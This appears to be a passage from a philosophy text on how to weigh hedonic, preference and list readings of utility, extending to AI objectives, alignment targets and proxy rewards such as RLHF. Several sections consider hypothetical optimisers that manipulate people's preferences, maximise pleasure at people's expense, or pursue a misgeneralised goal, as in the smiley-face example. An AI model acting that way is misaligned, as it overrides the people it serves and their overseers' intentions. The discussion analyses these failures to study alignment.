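A measure stipulated for one purpose is no help outside it. Suppose a government judges its pain clinics by hours of pain relieved, and its job centres by how many people get the work they wanted. Each service can rank its own projects. But when the treasury has a million pounds for one of them, it needs to know how many hours of pain relief are worth as much as getting one person the work they wanted, and it can't work that out from either measure.

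### Building a composite index

A composite index would include both the hours and the jobs. We can illustrate such an index with the town's legacy, since we already have hedonic, preference and list totals for the cinema (A), the rebate (B), the college (C) and the car park (D).

| How we combine the three totals | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add them as they are | 21 | 22 | 22 | 14 | B and C tie |
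| Double the hedonic totals first | 31 | 29 | 28 | 19 | A |
| Double the list totals first | 26 | 28 | 31 | 18 | C |
| Scale each reading from 0 to 1 first | 1.45 | 1.80 | 1.70 | 0 | B |

The town is the same in every row. Doubling the hedonic totals only expresses the same amounts of pleasure in units half the size.

We can work out exactly what the result depends on. Let *h*, *p* and *l* be the weights of one hedonic, preference and list point. Then

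- the cinema beats the rebate if 3*h* > 3*p* + *l*;
- the cinema beats the college if 4*h* > *p* + 4*l*;
- the rebate beats the college if *h* + 2*p* > 3*l*.

The exchange rate between the readings therefore determines which of the three ranks highest. More research on cinemas and colleges won't reveal that rate, because the table already includes everything such research could find.

Scaling each reading from 0 to 1 sets weights without anyone choosing them, so it is less neutral than it looks. The preference totals run from 5 to 9, while the other two ranges are five points wide, so a point on the preference reading gets 1.25 times the weight of a point on either of the others. As with the zero-one rule for people, the weights also depend on which options we include. Suppose a councillor proposes a statue of the mayor, with totals of 5, 1 and 4. No one should choose it, because it is worse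 than the car park on the preference reading and no better on the others. But including it doubles the range of the preference totals, which halves the weight of a preference point. The college now wins with 1.95, followed by the cinema with 1.83, and the rebate falls from first place to third with 1.80.

The council could prevent this by fixing the end points in advance, as the United Nations does for its Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, schooling and income. Whoever chooses the end points then also sets the exchange rate between the components.

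Multiplying each option's three totals makes the units irrelevant, since doubling every hedonic total doubles every product and leaves the ranking unchanged. The rebate and the college then tie at 378, and the cinema gets 300. However, the products depend on where each scale's zero is set. If we move the hedonic zero up by four points, the hedonic totals become 6, 3, 2 and 1, and the cinema comes first with 180, followed by the rebate with 162 and the college with 126.

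### Treating the readings as hypotheses

Someone who thinks that one of the readings is true, but doesn't know which, has a reason to give the readings particular weights. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) argue that we should treat uncertainty about ethics much like uncertainty about ordinary facts. In one of their examples, Julia is tempted to speed round a blind corner. She thinks the road is probably clear, but she should still slow down, because hitting someone would be far worse than getting to work a little late. Similarly, a theory of well-being that is probably false can matter to a decision when the stakes would be high if it were true.

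They recommend choosing the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness,

*p*₁ × *c*₁ + *p*₂ × *c*₂ + *p*₃ × *c*₃ + …

where *p*₁ is the person's credence (her degree of belief) in the first theory, and *c*₁ is the strength of her reasons for choosing the option if that theory is true.

MacAskill and his co-authors conclude from this that a person who is unsure which theory of well-being is true should give some weight to knowledge and the appreciation of beauty. These goods make a life better in themselves on some theories and have no value of their own on others, but they don't make a life worse on any. The argument is convincing when pursuing these goods requires giving up nothing of value on the other readings. But if the town has to give up a cinema to get a college, the council needs to know how much pleasure the college's advantage on the list reading is worth.

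Credences alone don't give the council a single measure, because it also needs an exchange rate between the readings' units. Suppose it gives the hedonic reading a credence of 50%, the preference reading 30% and the list reading 20%. If a point is worth the same on every reading, the cinema wins with 7.8, against 7.4 for the rebate and 6.9 for the college. If a point on the list reading is worth three points on either of the others, the college wins with 10.5, against 9.8 each for the cinema and the rebate. The result changes because the weight of a reading is its credence multiplied by the size of its unit.

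If we fix the rate using a case on which the theories agree, the result can depend on which case we choose. MacAskill and colleagues show this with two theories of how to distribute well-being. Utilitarians add up people's years of life, while prioritarians, who favour the badly off, here add up the square roots of each person's years. A drug would give Annie and Betty nine more years each, and both theories imply that saving both is twice as good as saving one. If the women are 16, saving one is worth 9 units to the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 to the prioritarian. If they are 64, it is worth 9 to the utilitarian and √73 − √64, or about 0.54, to the prioritarian. So one prioritarian unit equals 9 utilitarian units in the first case and about 16.5 in the second. Similarly, matching the hedonic and list readings on curing a migraine could give a different rate from matching them on making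 a friend.

### Giving each reading an equal say

If there is no true exchange rate between two theories, MacAskill and his co-authors would give theories with the same credence the same influence on decisions. The philosopher Ted Lockhart had tried to do this by treating every theory's best option as equally good and every theory's worst option as equally bad, which amounts to scaling each theory from 0 to 1.

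Lockhart's rule can give one theory far too much influence. Suppose Sophie has a credence of 1% in a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong, and 99% in a form of utilitarianism with limits on how good or bad things can get. On the utilitarian theory, the best possible outcome is saving ten billion lives, and the worst is forcing ten billion people to live in agony. A murderer is at her door, and she could save her family by lying. Lockhart's rule treats lying as being as bad on the first theory as the ten billion lives of agony are on the second, so she must not lie, even if her credence in the first theory is only one in a hundred million. The first theory has this much influence because it puts almost every option at the top or bottom of its scale. A theory of well-being on which every life is either free or unfree, with nothing in between, would have a similar advantage over hedonism.

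MacAskill and his co-authors therefore equalise the variance, which is the average squared distance of a theory's options from their mean. A theory that puts its options at the extremes then gets a narrower range. Owen Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord give two arguments for equalising variance in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*.

The first starts from the fact that a theory on which all options are equally good has no influence on a choice. We can measure how far each theory is from such indifference. If we treat the four hedonic totals as the coordinates of a point, (10, 7, 6, 5), the nearest point with equal coordinates is (7, 7, 7, 7). The distance between them is

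√(3² + 0² + 1² + 2²) = √14 ≈ 3.74

The distance is the same for the list reading and about 2.96 for the preference reading. It is always proportional to the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, so we can equalise the distances only by equalising the variances. If we measure in standard deviations from each reading's mean, the rebate scores highest at 1.52, followed by the college at 1.24, the cinema at 0.56 and the car park at −3.32.

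The result depends on how we measure distance. If we add up the differences, we should equalise the average distance from the median instead. If only the largest difference counts, we get Lockhart's rule again. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit that straight-line distance isn't obviously the right choice.

The second argument uses voting power, the chance that a vote decides an election. Suppose we don't yet know how much credence each theory will have, and we give one theory slightly more. If theories have an equal say when this extra credence is equally likely to change the decision, we should equalise the average gap between pairs of options. But a utilitarian cares more about getting her way when a million deaths are at stake than when a pinprick is. If we also count how much each theory gains by its own standards, we should equalise the variance. Variance is the only measure that both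 arguments can support, though each needs a further assumption to do so.

Andrew Sepielli, who also works on moral uncertainty, objected that Lockhart's rule was arbitrary and that fairness between theories is no guide to how they compare. Theories, unlike people, can't be treated unfairly. If very little is at stake on the hedonic reading, we should presumably count it as very little. MacAskill and colleagues accept this where there is a true rate of exchange between theories, and recommend giving theories equal influence only where there isn't one.

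Variance also depends on how we list the options, so even counting two designs for the car park separately would change the results. MacAskill and his co-authors respond by giving each option a size, so that the two designs share the size of the original car park. The council would then have to decide how large each option is. The mayor's statue is still a problem. If we include it and give all five options the same size, the college wins with 2.04, ahead of the rebate with 1.71 and the cinema with 1.66.

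We could avoid this by calculating the variance over all the options the council might ever face. MacAskill and Ord co-wrote both the book and the article but reach different conclusions about whether to do so. In the book, they tentatively prefer to use only the options at hand, because nobody knows where a tax rebate ranks among all conceivable options. In the article, they prefer the wider set, pointing out that the narrower method can recommend A over B, B over C, and C over A. The narrower method also doesn't allow for a decision mattering more on one theory than on another.

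In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson argues that methods which avoid comparing theories, including variance normalisation, can recommend a series of choices that is worse on every theory. This could happen if the council gives the readings equal credence and votes on three proposals in turn. Each proposal takes 3 from one of the hedonic, preference and list totals, a different one each time, and adds 1 to the other two. When the only options are yes and no, equalising the variances makes a loss of 3 count the same as a gain of 1, so each proposal passes by two readings to one. After all three, every total is down by 1. As with the developer's offers, any fixed exchange rate would have blocked at least one of the proposals.

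In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a researcher says that he, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord searched for a principled method and failed "in a certain sense". He adds that any method that respects unanimous agreement can be affected by irrelevant options like the statue, unless a single theory determines every choice.

### Favourite theories and moral parliaments

The council could avoid using exchange rates by acting on whichever theory it finds most credible, an approach known as My Favourite Theory. With 40% credence in the hedonic reading, 35% in the preference reading and 25% in the list reading, it would build the cinema. But each reading is a family of theories. If the council splits its 40% equally between the view that pleasure is a single feeling and the view that it is an attitude, each gets 20%. Unless the council splits the preference reading too, that reading becomes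 the favourite, and the council gives the town a rebate instead, even though its total credence in the hedonic reading is still 40%.

Gustafsson's objection applies here as well. Suppose the council commissions a study that is equally likely to lead it to favour the hedonic reading or the preference reading. If it comes to favour the hedonic reading, it will adopt a plan that adds 1 to the hedonic total and takes 3 from the preference total. If it comes to favour the preference reading, it will adopt a plan that adds 1 to the preference total and takes 3 from the hedonic total. On average it loses 1 on each reading, so it would do better on both by deciding now to reject both plans.

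Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord suggested a moral parliament, in which each theory has imaginary delegates in proportion to its credence and the delegates bargain. How they bargain matters. One well-known rule, from the mathematician John Nash, multiplies each side's gains compared with what happens if the talks fail. If the town then gets the car park, and the readings have equal numbers of delegates, the scores are:

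- cinema: 5 × 1 × 1 = 5
- rebate: 2 × 4 × 2 = 16
- college: 1 × 2 × 5 = 10

The rebate wins. But suppose the fallback, if the delegates can't agree, is the smaller cinema, with totals of 8, 4 and 3. The hedonic delegates would then reject the rebate and the college, because both have lower hedonic totals than the smaller cinema, and the parliament could agree only on the full-sized cinema. The delegates never compare units, but the outcome depends on the fallback.

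### Hedging when no reading is the true one

Giving the hedonic reading a credence of 50% means thinking it has an even chance of being true. But if "utility" is indeterminate between the three readings, none of them is the one true reading. Someone who knew every fact about the town still could not say whether the cinema or the college produces more utility, and she would have no uncertainty to hedge against, because there would be nothing further to know.

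She might still want a compromise, and she could use the same arithmetic to find one. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest, more speculatively, that their method could balance goods that have no common measure, such as people's well-being and the environment. But her weights would then reflect her decision about how to compromise, and no discovery about well-being could show them to be wrong.

Non-cognitivists have a related difficulty. They think that moral judgements express attitudes instead of beliefs, so they need to explain what it is to be unsure of a moral judgement. Sepielli suggests that a person's certainty that an act is wrong is the degree to which she is in favour of blaming people for it. Since she is fully certain that the act either is or isn't wrong, she must be fully in favour of "blaming or not blaming". MacAskill and colleagues think this has absurd results. By analogy,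 someone who was strongly but not fully in favour of being happy would have to prefer "being happy or not being happy" to being happy. They leave open the possibility that non-cognitivists could solve the problem.

A council may not know whether any reading is true, which gives it a good reason to hedge. If it gives every reading some weight and chooses the option with the largest weighted total, no other option can be better on one reading and at least as good on the rest. The choice is therefore permissible if no reading is true, and if one is true, the council has taken account of how likely each was. Hedging still requires the council to pick an exchange rate.

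### When the readings agree anyway

Some utilitarians think the choice between readings of utility makes little practical difference. People tend to want things that are on most lists of goods, and they are usually happier when they get what they want. So, they argue, all plausible readings favour the same broad policies.

The three readings agree about policies that affect something they all depend on. A child with malaria feels awful, wants to be well and misses school, so preventing malaria is good for her on all three readings. The same is true of preventing famine or torture. When the benefits are large and the costs small, as with the smallpox vaccine, the verdict is the same across a wide range of exchange rates.

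The argument is much weaker when a policy trades one source of well-being for another, such as creating better-paid jobs that leave less time for sleep, or moving money from mobility problems to depression. Agreeing that two programmes are both worth having also doesn't settle how to divide a budget between them. Someone trying to do the most good will have rejected the obviously worse programmes early on, so her hard choices will often be between programmes close in value, where a small change in the exchange rate can reverse the ranking.

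The agreement also depends on what people are like now. A policy that altered their minds directly could separate their pleasures from their desires and achievements. If a government gave everyone Heathwood's complacency pill, or arranged for future generations to feel bliss while doing nothing, the hedonic total might rise enormously while the list total collapsed. The government's choice of reading would then matter a great deal.

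## Writing utility into an optimiser's objective

A town council that can't rank the cinema against the college may choose either and admit that it had no further reason. A program that picks the highest-scoring option can't do this, because it needs a score for each. A programmer has to write a function that assigns a number to any outcome. If the hedonic reading of utility favours the cinema and the list reading favours the college, she settles the disagreement by writing the function, whether or not she knows the two readings disagree.

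Designers often settle such questions without meaning to. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, gives the example of a self-driving car. At each moment its software adds up weighted penalties for danger, discomfort, wasted energy and so on, and takes the path with the lowest total. Engineers choose the weights by testing which ones make the car drive reliably. According to Wang, the weights also determine how the car distributes risk, though nobody claims that they express a defensible view about who should bear how much.

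In reinforcement learning, the objective is a reward, a number that a program (called an agent) receives after each step. The agent tries actions and learns which ones bring the most reward over time. Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, compared such an agent to a hedonistic act utilitarian, because it treats reward much as Bentham treated pleasure and judges each act by how much of it will follow. But a designer can base the reward on pleasant moods, satisfied preferences or years of schooling, and Roff accepts that the design of the reward determines which value the agent serves. The agent resembles a utilitarian only if the designer also makes its reward depend on how everyone fares.

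### Goals that fit into one number

Some goals can't be written as a reward. In his reward hypothesis, the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that we can understand every goal as maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out which goals this is true of. They treat a goal as a ranking of histories, which are sequences of what the agent observes and does, and of lotteries between histories. Under their interpretation, a reward that depends only on the latest step can express the goal if and only if the ranking satisfies five axioms.

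Four of these are von Neumann and Morgenstern's. The fifth, temporal γ-indifference, concerns time. If we add the same step to the beginning of two histories, the gap in value between them must shrink by a factor that depends only on that step, or stay the same. The value of a history then has the form

*u*(*t* followed by *h*) = *r*(*t*) + *γ*(*t*) × *u*(*h*)

where *r*(*t*) is the reward for the step *t*, *h* is everything that comes after it, and *γ*(*t*) is a number between 0 and 1.

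The fifth axiom excludes some ordinary preferences, such as a liking for variety. Suppose Ann would rather see a film tonight and a concert tomorrow than two films, and would rather see a concert and then a film than two concerts. Her first preference requires concerts to earn more reward than films, and her second requires the opposite. A designer can fix this by letting the reward also depend on what Ann did the night before. For Parfit's global preferences, which are about whole lives, the reward might have to depend on everything that had happened so far. Bowling and his co-authors note that the other four axioms guarantee that such a reward exists, but that a machine with limited memory may not be able to compute it.

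This makes some readings of utility easier to program than others. Kahneman's total utility adds up the utility of each moment and ignores the order of moments, so it fits the formula with *γ* equal to 1. A designer who wants a simple reward has a practical reason to prefer such a sum, but that isn't evidence that a person's good is a sum of moments.

Completeness is a more serious restriction for anyone who thinks that "utility" has several readings. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, point out that writing a goal as a reward function means denying that some outcomes are incomparable. Giving the cinema and the college the same score doesn't avoid this, because it ranks them as equally good. Abel and his co-authors would keep rewards, but they want designers to know what they give up by using them and to consider other ways of describing goals.

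A cautious designer might instead maximise utility on one reading while protecting another, for example by asking for as much pleasure as possible provided that the list total is at least 5 on average. Plan A offers 6 units of pleasure and a list total of 5, and plan B offers 10 and 4, so the machine should choose A. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that plan C, with no pleasure and a list total of 7, will replace whichever plan the machine chooses. Choosing A then gives averages of 3 and 6, while choosing B gives 5 and 5.5. Both meet the minimum, so the machine should now choose B. This switch violates the independence axiom, so no standard reward can express the designer's goal. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) extends the point to animals, on the grounds that some of their drives work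 like minimum requirements.

Programmers have methods for goals with minimum requirements, but someone still has to set the minimum. They also cannot avoid the choice by training one machine on each reading and averaging the machines' behaviour. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, imagine a rat that wants a big cheese and either a small blue one or a small pink one. If we average the routes for these two options, the rat might walk straight to the big cheese. A rat that wanted all three cheeses would take a different route and collect them.

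### Machines that never find a choice hard

Engineers whose machines have several objectives usually either combine the objectives into a single score or use Pareto optimisation, in which a program lists every option that can't be improved on one objective without making it worse on another. Wang argues that neither method can identify a hard choice, by which he means a choice between unranked options, such as the cinema and the college.

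A single score can't leave two options unranked, because it either puts one above the other or makes them tie. A Pareto list can, but it leaves too many options unranked. Wang gives the example of choosing between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Each option is better in some respect, so both are on the list, although nobody would find the choice difficult. The list would also include two options that the chooser thought exactly equal. A Pareto list is still useful for discarding bad options. Researchers who simulated hundreds of ways to allocate donated livers in the United States used one to do this, then left the choice among the remaining policies to the people responsible for it.

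Wang gives three reasons why this limitation matters. If no exact set of weights is correct, we can't align a machine with our values by giving it the correct weights. We might also distrust a machine that finds every choice easy, as we would distrust someone who found it easy to choose between fighting the Nazis and caring for his elderly mother. And a machine that learns from people's choices will misread some of them. Someone who goes to Lisbon instead of Barcelona may have preferred Lisbon, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it after a lot of thought, and the booking looks the same in each case.

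The argument about trust is the weakest. As Wang concedes, we have relied for decades on software that can't recognise a hard choice, and a car that stopped to deliberate at every junction would be dangerous. His argument about weights is more convincing. He thinks pure utilitarianism may escape it because utilitarians have only one thing to maximise, but that assumes "utility" refers to a single quantity. If the word has several admissible readings, a machine that maximises utility has to weight them against each other, just as a machine that balances fairness and efficiency has to weight those two goals.

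Wang suggests giving a machine several scoring functions with slightly different weights. If one option scores highest on all of them, the machine chooses it. Otherwise, it reports that the choice is hard. With one function for each reading, the machine would behave like the committee that ranks two options only when all its members agree. Wang hasn't tested the idea, and the designer would still have to decide which functions to include.

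A machine that has found a hard choice can refer it to a person or pick at random. People sometimes rethink what they want instead, until they have a preference. Wang argues that no known technology lets machines revise their objectives as freely as people do, and that it might be dangerous to build a machine that could, because it might change its objectives to something we didn't want.

His argument applies less directly to language models, which produce text and can easily write that a choice is hard. But developers also train these models to meet several objectives, and Wang argues that training combines them into one score. If so, the developers have made the trade-offs before anyone asks the model a question.

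### Picking the best of a million

The choice of reading matters more when an optimiser searches more options. Suppose the hedonic and preference totals of the available options follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.8, and we measure each total in standard deviations from its average. If a machine picks the option with the most pleasure out of 100, that option will have an average hedonic score of 2.51. Its average preference score will be 0.8 times as much, or 2.01. If the machine had searched for preference satisfaction directly, it would have reached 2.51 on that reading, so it has forgone 0.50. In general, the expected loss is

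(1 − *ρ*) × *m*

where *ρ* is the correlation and *m* is the average score of the best option on the reading the machine is using.

| Options searched | Hedonic score of the winner | Its preference score | Preference score forgone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.23 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.01 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 3.08 | 0.77 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 3.89 | 0.97 |

The preference score keeps rising as the search widens. So on these assumptions, someone who cares only about preferences would still prefer a powerful pleasure-maximising machine to a weak one. She always loses a fifth of the score she could have had, so the amount she loses grows as the search widens.

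The blogger Scott Alexander discussed this pattern in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018), crediting an earlier post on the forum Less Wrong. Grip strength and arm strength are strongly correlated, but in the data he shows, the person with the strongest arm doesn't have the strongest grip. He thought happiness was similar because it combines correlated things, such as positive emotion and a sense of meaning. A reply, *Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"*, objects that positive emotion and meaning are negatively correlated, because the most meaningful lives involve constant struggle. If that is right, a wider search for positive emotion leads to less meaning. With a correlation of −0.5, the option with the most positive emotion out of 100 would have an average meaning score of −1.25, and the best out of a million would have −2.43.

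Even a high correlation is little protection if some options are extreme. Suppose we add one option to the million, with a hedonic score of 20 and a preference score of −20. The correlation across all the options is still 0.80 to two decimal places. Someone who checked 100 of them at random would have about a one in 10,000 chance of seeing the new one, and would probably conclude that pleasure and preference satisfaction go together. But a machine that picks whichever option has the highest hedonic score will choose the new one, and the preference score will be nearly 25 standard deviations lower than it could have been.

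### What each reading would favour without limit

Thought experiments about well-being offer many extreme options. If utility means pleasure, an unlimited optimiser would try to produce it with as few resources as possible. If machines could do the work of Smart's electrode operator, the optimiser would have no reason to let him leave his switch. It might also replace him with a simpler creature that felt as much pleasure and needed less food.

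On the preference reading, it may be easier for an optimiser to change what people want than to give them what they want now. If utility depends on the preferences people end up with, the optimiser could hand out something like Heathwood's complacency pill and make everyone want whatever was already plentiful. The designer could prevent this by counting only the preferences people have today, but then the optimiser would keep satisfying those preferences after people had changed their minds.

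A machine that maximised the goods on a list might teach entomology to everyone, including people like Henry who will never care about insects. A designer could add freedom to the list, but the machine would still override people's wishes whenever the knowledge gained outweighed the loss of freedom. To prevent that, she would have to decide that no amount of knowledge could outweigh a loss of freedom. On a hybrid view, which counts knowledge only if people enjoy it, the machine would also have to make them enjoy entomology, and altering their tastes might be the easiest way.

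A hedonist may reply that universal bliss would be best, and that we recoil from it only because our intuitions developed in a world where it wasn't available. She might be right, but a designer who isn't sure would be taking a huge risk by giving a powerful machine only her interpretation of utility.

### Preferences as the target

Most people who have tried to align AI systems with human values have aimed at preferences. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in 2019 that a machine should try to satisfy human preferences while remaining uncertain about what they are. Such a machine has a reason to ask before it does anything drastic. But its design assumes that preferences are what matters. If Henry truthfully says he doesn't care about insects, the machine has nothing more to ask him, but a list theorist would still wonder whether entomology might be good for him.

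Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call this general approach preferentism and divide it into four theses:

1. People act, at least approximately, so as to satisfy their preferences as far as possible, and a utility or reward function can represent those preferences.
2. Rational agents maximise expected utility, and we should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
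3. An AI system that serves one person should maximise the satisfaction of her preferences.
4. An AI system that serves many people should maximise the satisfaction of their combined preferences.

Most approaches to alignment assume at least two of these, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue against all four. People use rules of thumb instead of maximising, and they form preferences from their reasons and values, some of which they may never have weighed against each other. Rational agents don't need a complete and consistent ranking of everything, so we could build machines with more limited preferences suited to a particular task. Expected utility theory also doesn't tell us which preferences are acceptable. A machine that serves one person has to deal with preferences that may change or conflict from one situation to another. Combining many people's preferences raises the further problem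 that they disagree about values.

They propose instead that an AI system should follow norms suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, which the people affected would negotiate. A designer could then build a tutor or a travel agent without deciding what utility is. This gives up on maximising utility, so a utilitarian would ask whether the norms lead to more of it, and her answer may depend on which reading of utility she uses. Following the norms can also require a choice between the readings. A good medical assistant respects what a patient wants and tries to keep her healthy, and when she refuses treatment, it can't do both. Wang similarly objects that norms for a role can produce hard choices too. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, notes that nurses may focus on holistic care and patient advocacy while physicians focus on diagnosis and treatment, even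 though both professions accept the same ethical principles.

Preferences seem to have remained the usual target. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences instead. The sample probably exaggerates this, because they searched for papers that cited four influential articles, several of which are about training systems on people's preferences. Researchers who take a different approach have less reason to cite those articles. The sample also covers only 2016 to 2024, so it misses more recent work.

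### Flourishing and richer models of value

A designer could instead aim at well-being directly, but would still have to choose between the same three readings of it. *Wellbeing*, a page of an AI safety textbook, calls improving people's well-being a plausible overall goal for AI systems and then lists those three readings.

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, propose that AI systems should support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. They think a system can obey every safety rule and still flatter or distract its users. Their account of flourishing includes physical and mental health, life satisfaction, meaning, character and close relationships, so it looks like a list of goods. But they warn against paternalism and against treating well-being as a single objective to maximise. They want users and communities to decide which goals a system should pursue.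 Someone might choose an assistant that simply follows instructions, or one that holds her to her long-term plans.

This makes people's considered choices decisive, so it is closer to the preference reading than the list suggests. If someone thoughtfully chooses an assistant that helps her play video games all day, Laukkonen and colleagues seem committed to letting her have it, even if she loses touch with her friends. They could say that this respects her freedom without being good for her. A utilitarian who held the list reading would have to weigh the lost friendships against the freedom.

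Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, want machines to use what they call thick models of value, which represent why people care about things as well as what they choose. They object that a preference ranking treats an addiction the same way as a deeply held value. Someone who wants to feel close to her friends may spend hours scrolling through social media, and a company that goes by her behaviour will conclude that she wants to scroll. Economists can exclude choices made under the influence of addiction, or count only informed preferences. But Edelman and colleagues point out that economists then need some other theory to determine which choices to exclude. Heathwood raised the same difficulty for desire theorists who appeal to "properly idealised" preferences.

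A thick model might help an assistant work out that a user who asks about health wants vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life. That would be an advantage on any of the three readings, because helping people usually requires understanding them. It wouldn't settle what the assistant should do if the user understood herself well and still wanted something that would make her miserable. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical and that few systems use them.

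Developers have begun to put values into words. In Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, a model criticises its own answers using a set of written principles. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. Edelman and colleagues think such texts have too little structure to support reliable reasoning about values. When a vague principle fails in a new situation, the developer has to patch it.

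A vague written principle has an advantage here, because it doesn't need an exchange rate between competing goods. Suppose a developer instructs a model to consider users' long-term interests, and a student asks for help applying for a well-paid job that she expects to make her less happy. A hedonist and a preference theorist could both endorse the instruction but disagree about whether the job is in her interest. The model still has to produce an answer, so its training will determine how it handles the disagreement, even if nobody at the developer has thought about it.

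### Utilities fitted to a model's choices

Researchers can also work in the other direction and derive a utility function from an AI model's choices. They might ask a model many times which of two outcomes it would choose, and then look for numbers that predict its answers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the formula that AI researchers most often use for inconsistent choices. The probability of choosing an option *c* is proportional to

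exp(*β* × E[*U*(*c*)])

where E[*U*(*c*)] is the expected utility of the option, and a larger *β* means more consistent choices. If a model chooses to save a museum over a park 73% of the time, and we set *β* to 1, the museum's utility is one unit higher. If we set *β* to 0.5, it is two units higher. The model has behaved in the same way in both cases.

These numbers summarise the model's choices. They don't show that saving the museum would make anyone better off, just as Broome's thorough brushing didn't show that brushing that way was good for his teeth. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also cite Armstrong and Mindermann, who found that a person's behaviour alone can't rule out that she is trying to satisfy her preferences as little as possible. We reject that idea about people because we know other things about them, but we know much less about what, if anything, a model wants.

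The choices may also not reveal stable preferences. Li cites a 2024 study in which language models had a coherent set of values only when the prompt gave them a personality to adopt. According to Wang, studies of how rationally language models choose assume that a model either prefers one option or is indifferent, so they couldn't detect a gap in its ranking.

A utility function that predicts a model's choices perfectly doesn't show that the model can be better or worse off, because it would fit those choices equally well if the model couldn't. So the preference reading doesn't by itself imply that a model is better off when it gets what it chooses.

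## Proxies for utility that fit more than one reading

Most developers train a system to increase something they can measure, such as clicks or ratings, rather than writing a utility function by hand. This proxy can fail because it measures its target badly or because it fits several targets equally well.

The hospital's target of seeing patients within four hours was a bad measure. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) describes the general pattern, which social scientists call Goodhart's law or Campbell's law. The more people use an indicator as a target, the less reliably it measures the value it was meant to represent. Teachers judged by exam results teach to the exam, and scientists whose university counts papers split their findings into more papers. The remedy is a better measure, which a ministry could look for by checking whether patients recover.

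A proxy can also be accurate without settling which reading of utility it measures. Suppose a company trains an assistant on a thousand evenings that people rated as good. On each, people enjoyed themselves, did what they had wanted to do and spent time with friends. The ratings contain no mistakes, but they fit all three readings of utility, and another thousand evenings like these wouldn't narrow the readings down. The company would need evenings that are good on one reading but not on another, and it would have to decide how to rate them.

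An objective can measure its target badly and also have a target that fits only one reading of utility. Heylighen retells a story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, about a machine that measures human happiness by counting smiling faces and fills the universe with tiny smileys. Smiles are a bad measure of pleasure, so Goodhart's law explains the disaster. But even a perfect measure of pleasure would satisfy only hedonists, who equate utility with pleasure.

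### Smiling faces and printed words

In 2022, the company Aligned AI built HappyFaces, an image benchmark for studying proxies that fit more than one target. In the labelled pictures, every smiling person has the word HAPPY printed over the image, and every unsmiling person has the word SAD. A program that sorts these pictures perfectly may have learned to recognise smiles or to read the words. The labels don't determine how it should classify a smiling face with SAD printed on it.

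The benchmark requires a program to find both rules. The program gets a second, unlabelled set of pictures in which some faces and words conflict. Aligned AI then tests it on equal numbers of all four combinations. A program that had learned only to recognise smiles would get every expression right and half the words, an average of 75%, so only a higher score shows that it has found both rules.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) describes one way to do this. The method trains several classifiers that all fit the labels but classify the unlabelled pictures differently, then uses a little extra information to choose between them. On HappyFaces, it works best when faces and words conflict in about half of the unlabelled pictures. When only a tenth conflicted, the best result Aligned AI reported was 92.5%. This matters because conflicts may be rare in the data developers have.

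One answer from whoever collected the pictures can then settle which rule to use, because she knows whether she wanted to detect emotions or read words. Research on this problem usually assumes that there is such an answer. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) describes the aim as finding several hypotheses that fit the training data, in the hope that one of them will also work on new data. The hypotheses that fail there are "spurious". A hedonist can call the preference and list readings spurious, but someone who thinks "utility" is indeterminate can't, because she doesn't think any of the readings is the right one.

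DeepMind (2022) raised a similar worry about more capable systems. It imagined two systems that behave identically during training, although only one has the goal its developers intended. Training could produce either, even if the developers reward only behaviour they want.

Heylighen is less worried about language models, because they learn human values from their training text. From novels, for example, they presumably learn that a universe of smileys isn't a happy one. But the forum post *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* points out that an AI could understand what people mean by "happiness" and still pursue something else that happened to fit its rewards. With utility, even understanding what people mean may not be enough, because they write about well-being in ways that fit all three readings.

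### What a rating reports

Developers train many language models on human ratings, usually by a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes two replies to the same request, and a person picks one. After collecting many such choices, the developers fit a second program, called a reward model, which gives every reply a score *r*. It predicts that people will pick reply A over reply B with probability

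P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

The Bradley-Terry model is the two-option case of the formula researchers use to derive utilities from a language model's choices. Developers use it to score replies, adjusting the scores until the choices people actually made are as probable as possible. They then train the language model to write replies with high scores, while keeping it fairly close to the original model.

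This procedure does not record why someone picked a reply. Suppose a student asks for comments on an essay. Reply A praises it, and reply B points out that the main argument fails. She might pick A because it is more pleasant to read, or B because she wants a better mark. A teacher rating the replies for her might pick B because it is the better criticism, regardless of what she enjoys or wants. His choice would be evidence of her utility only if good criticism benefits her.

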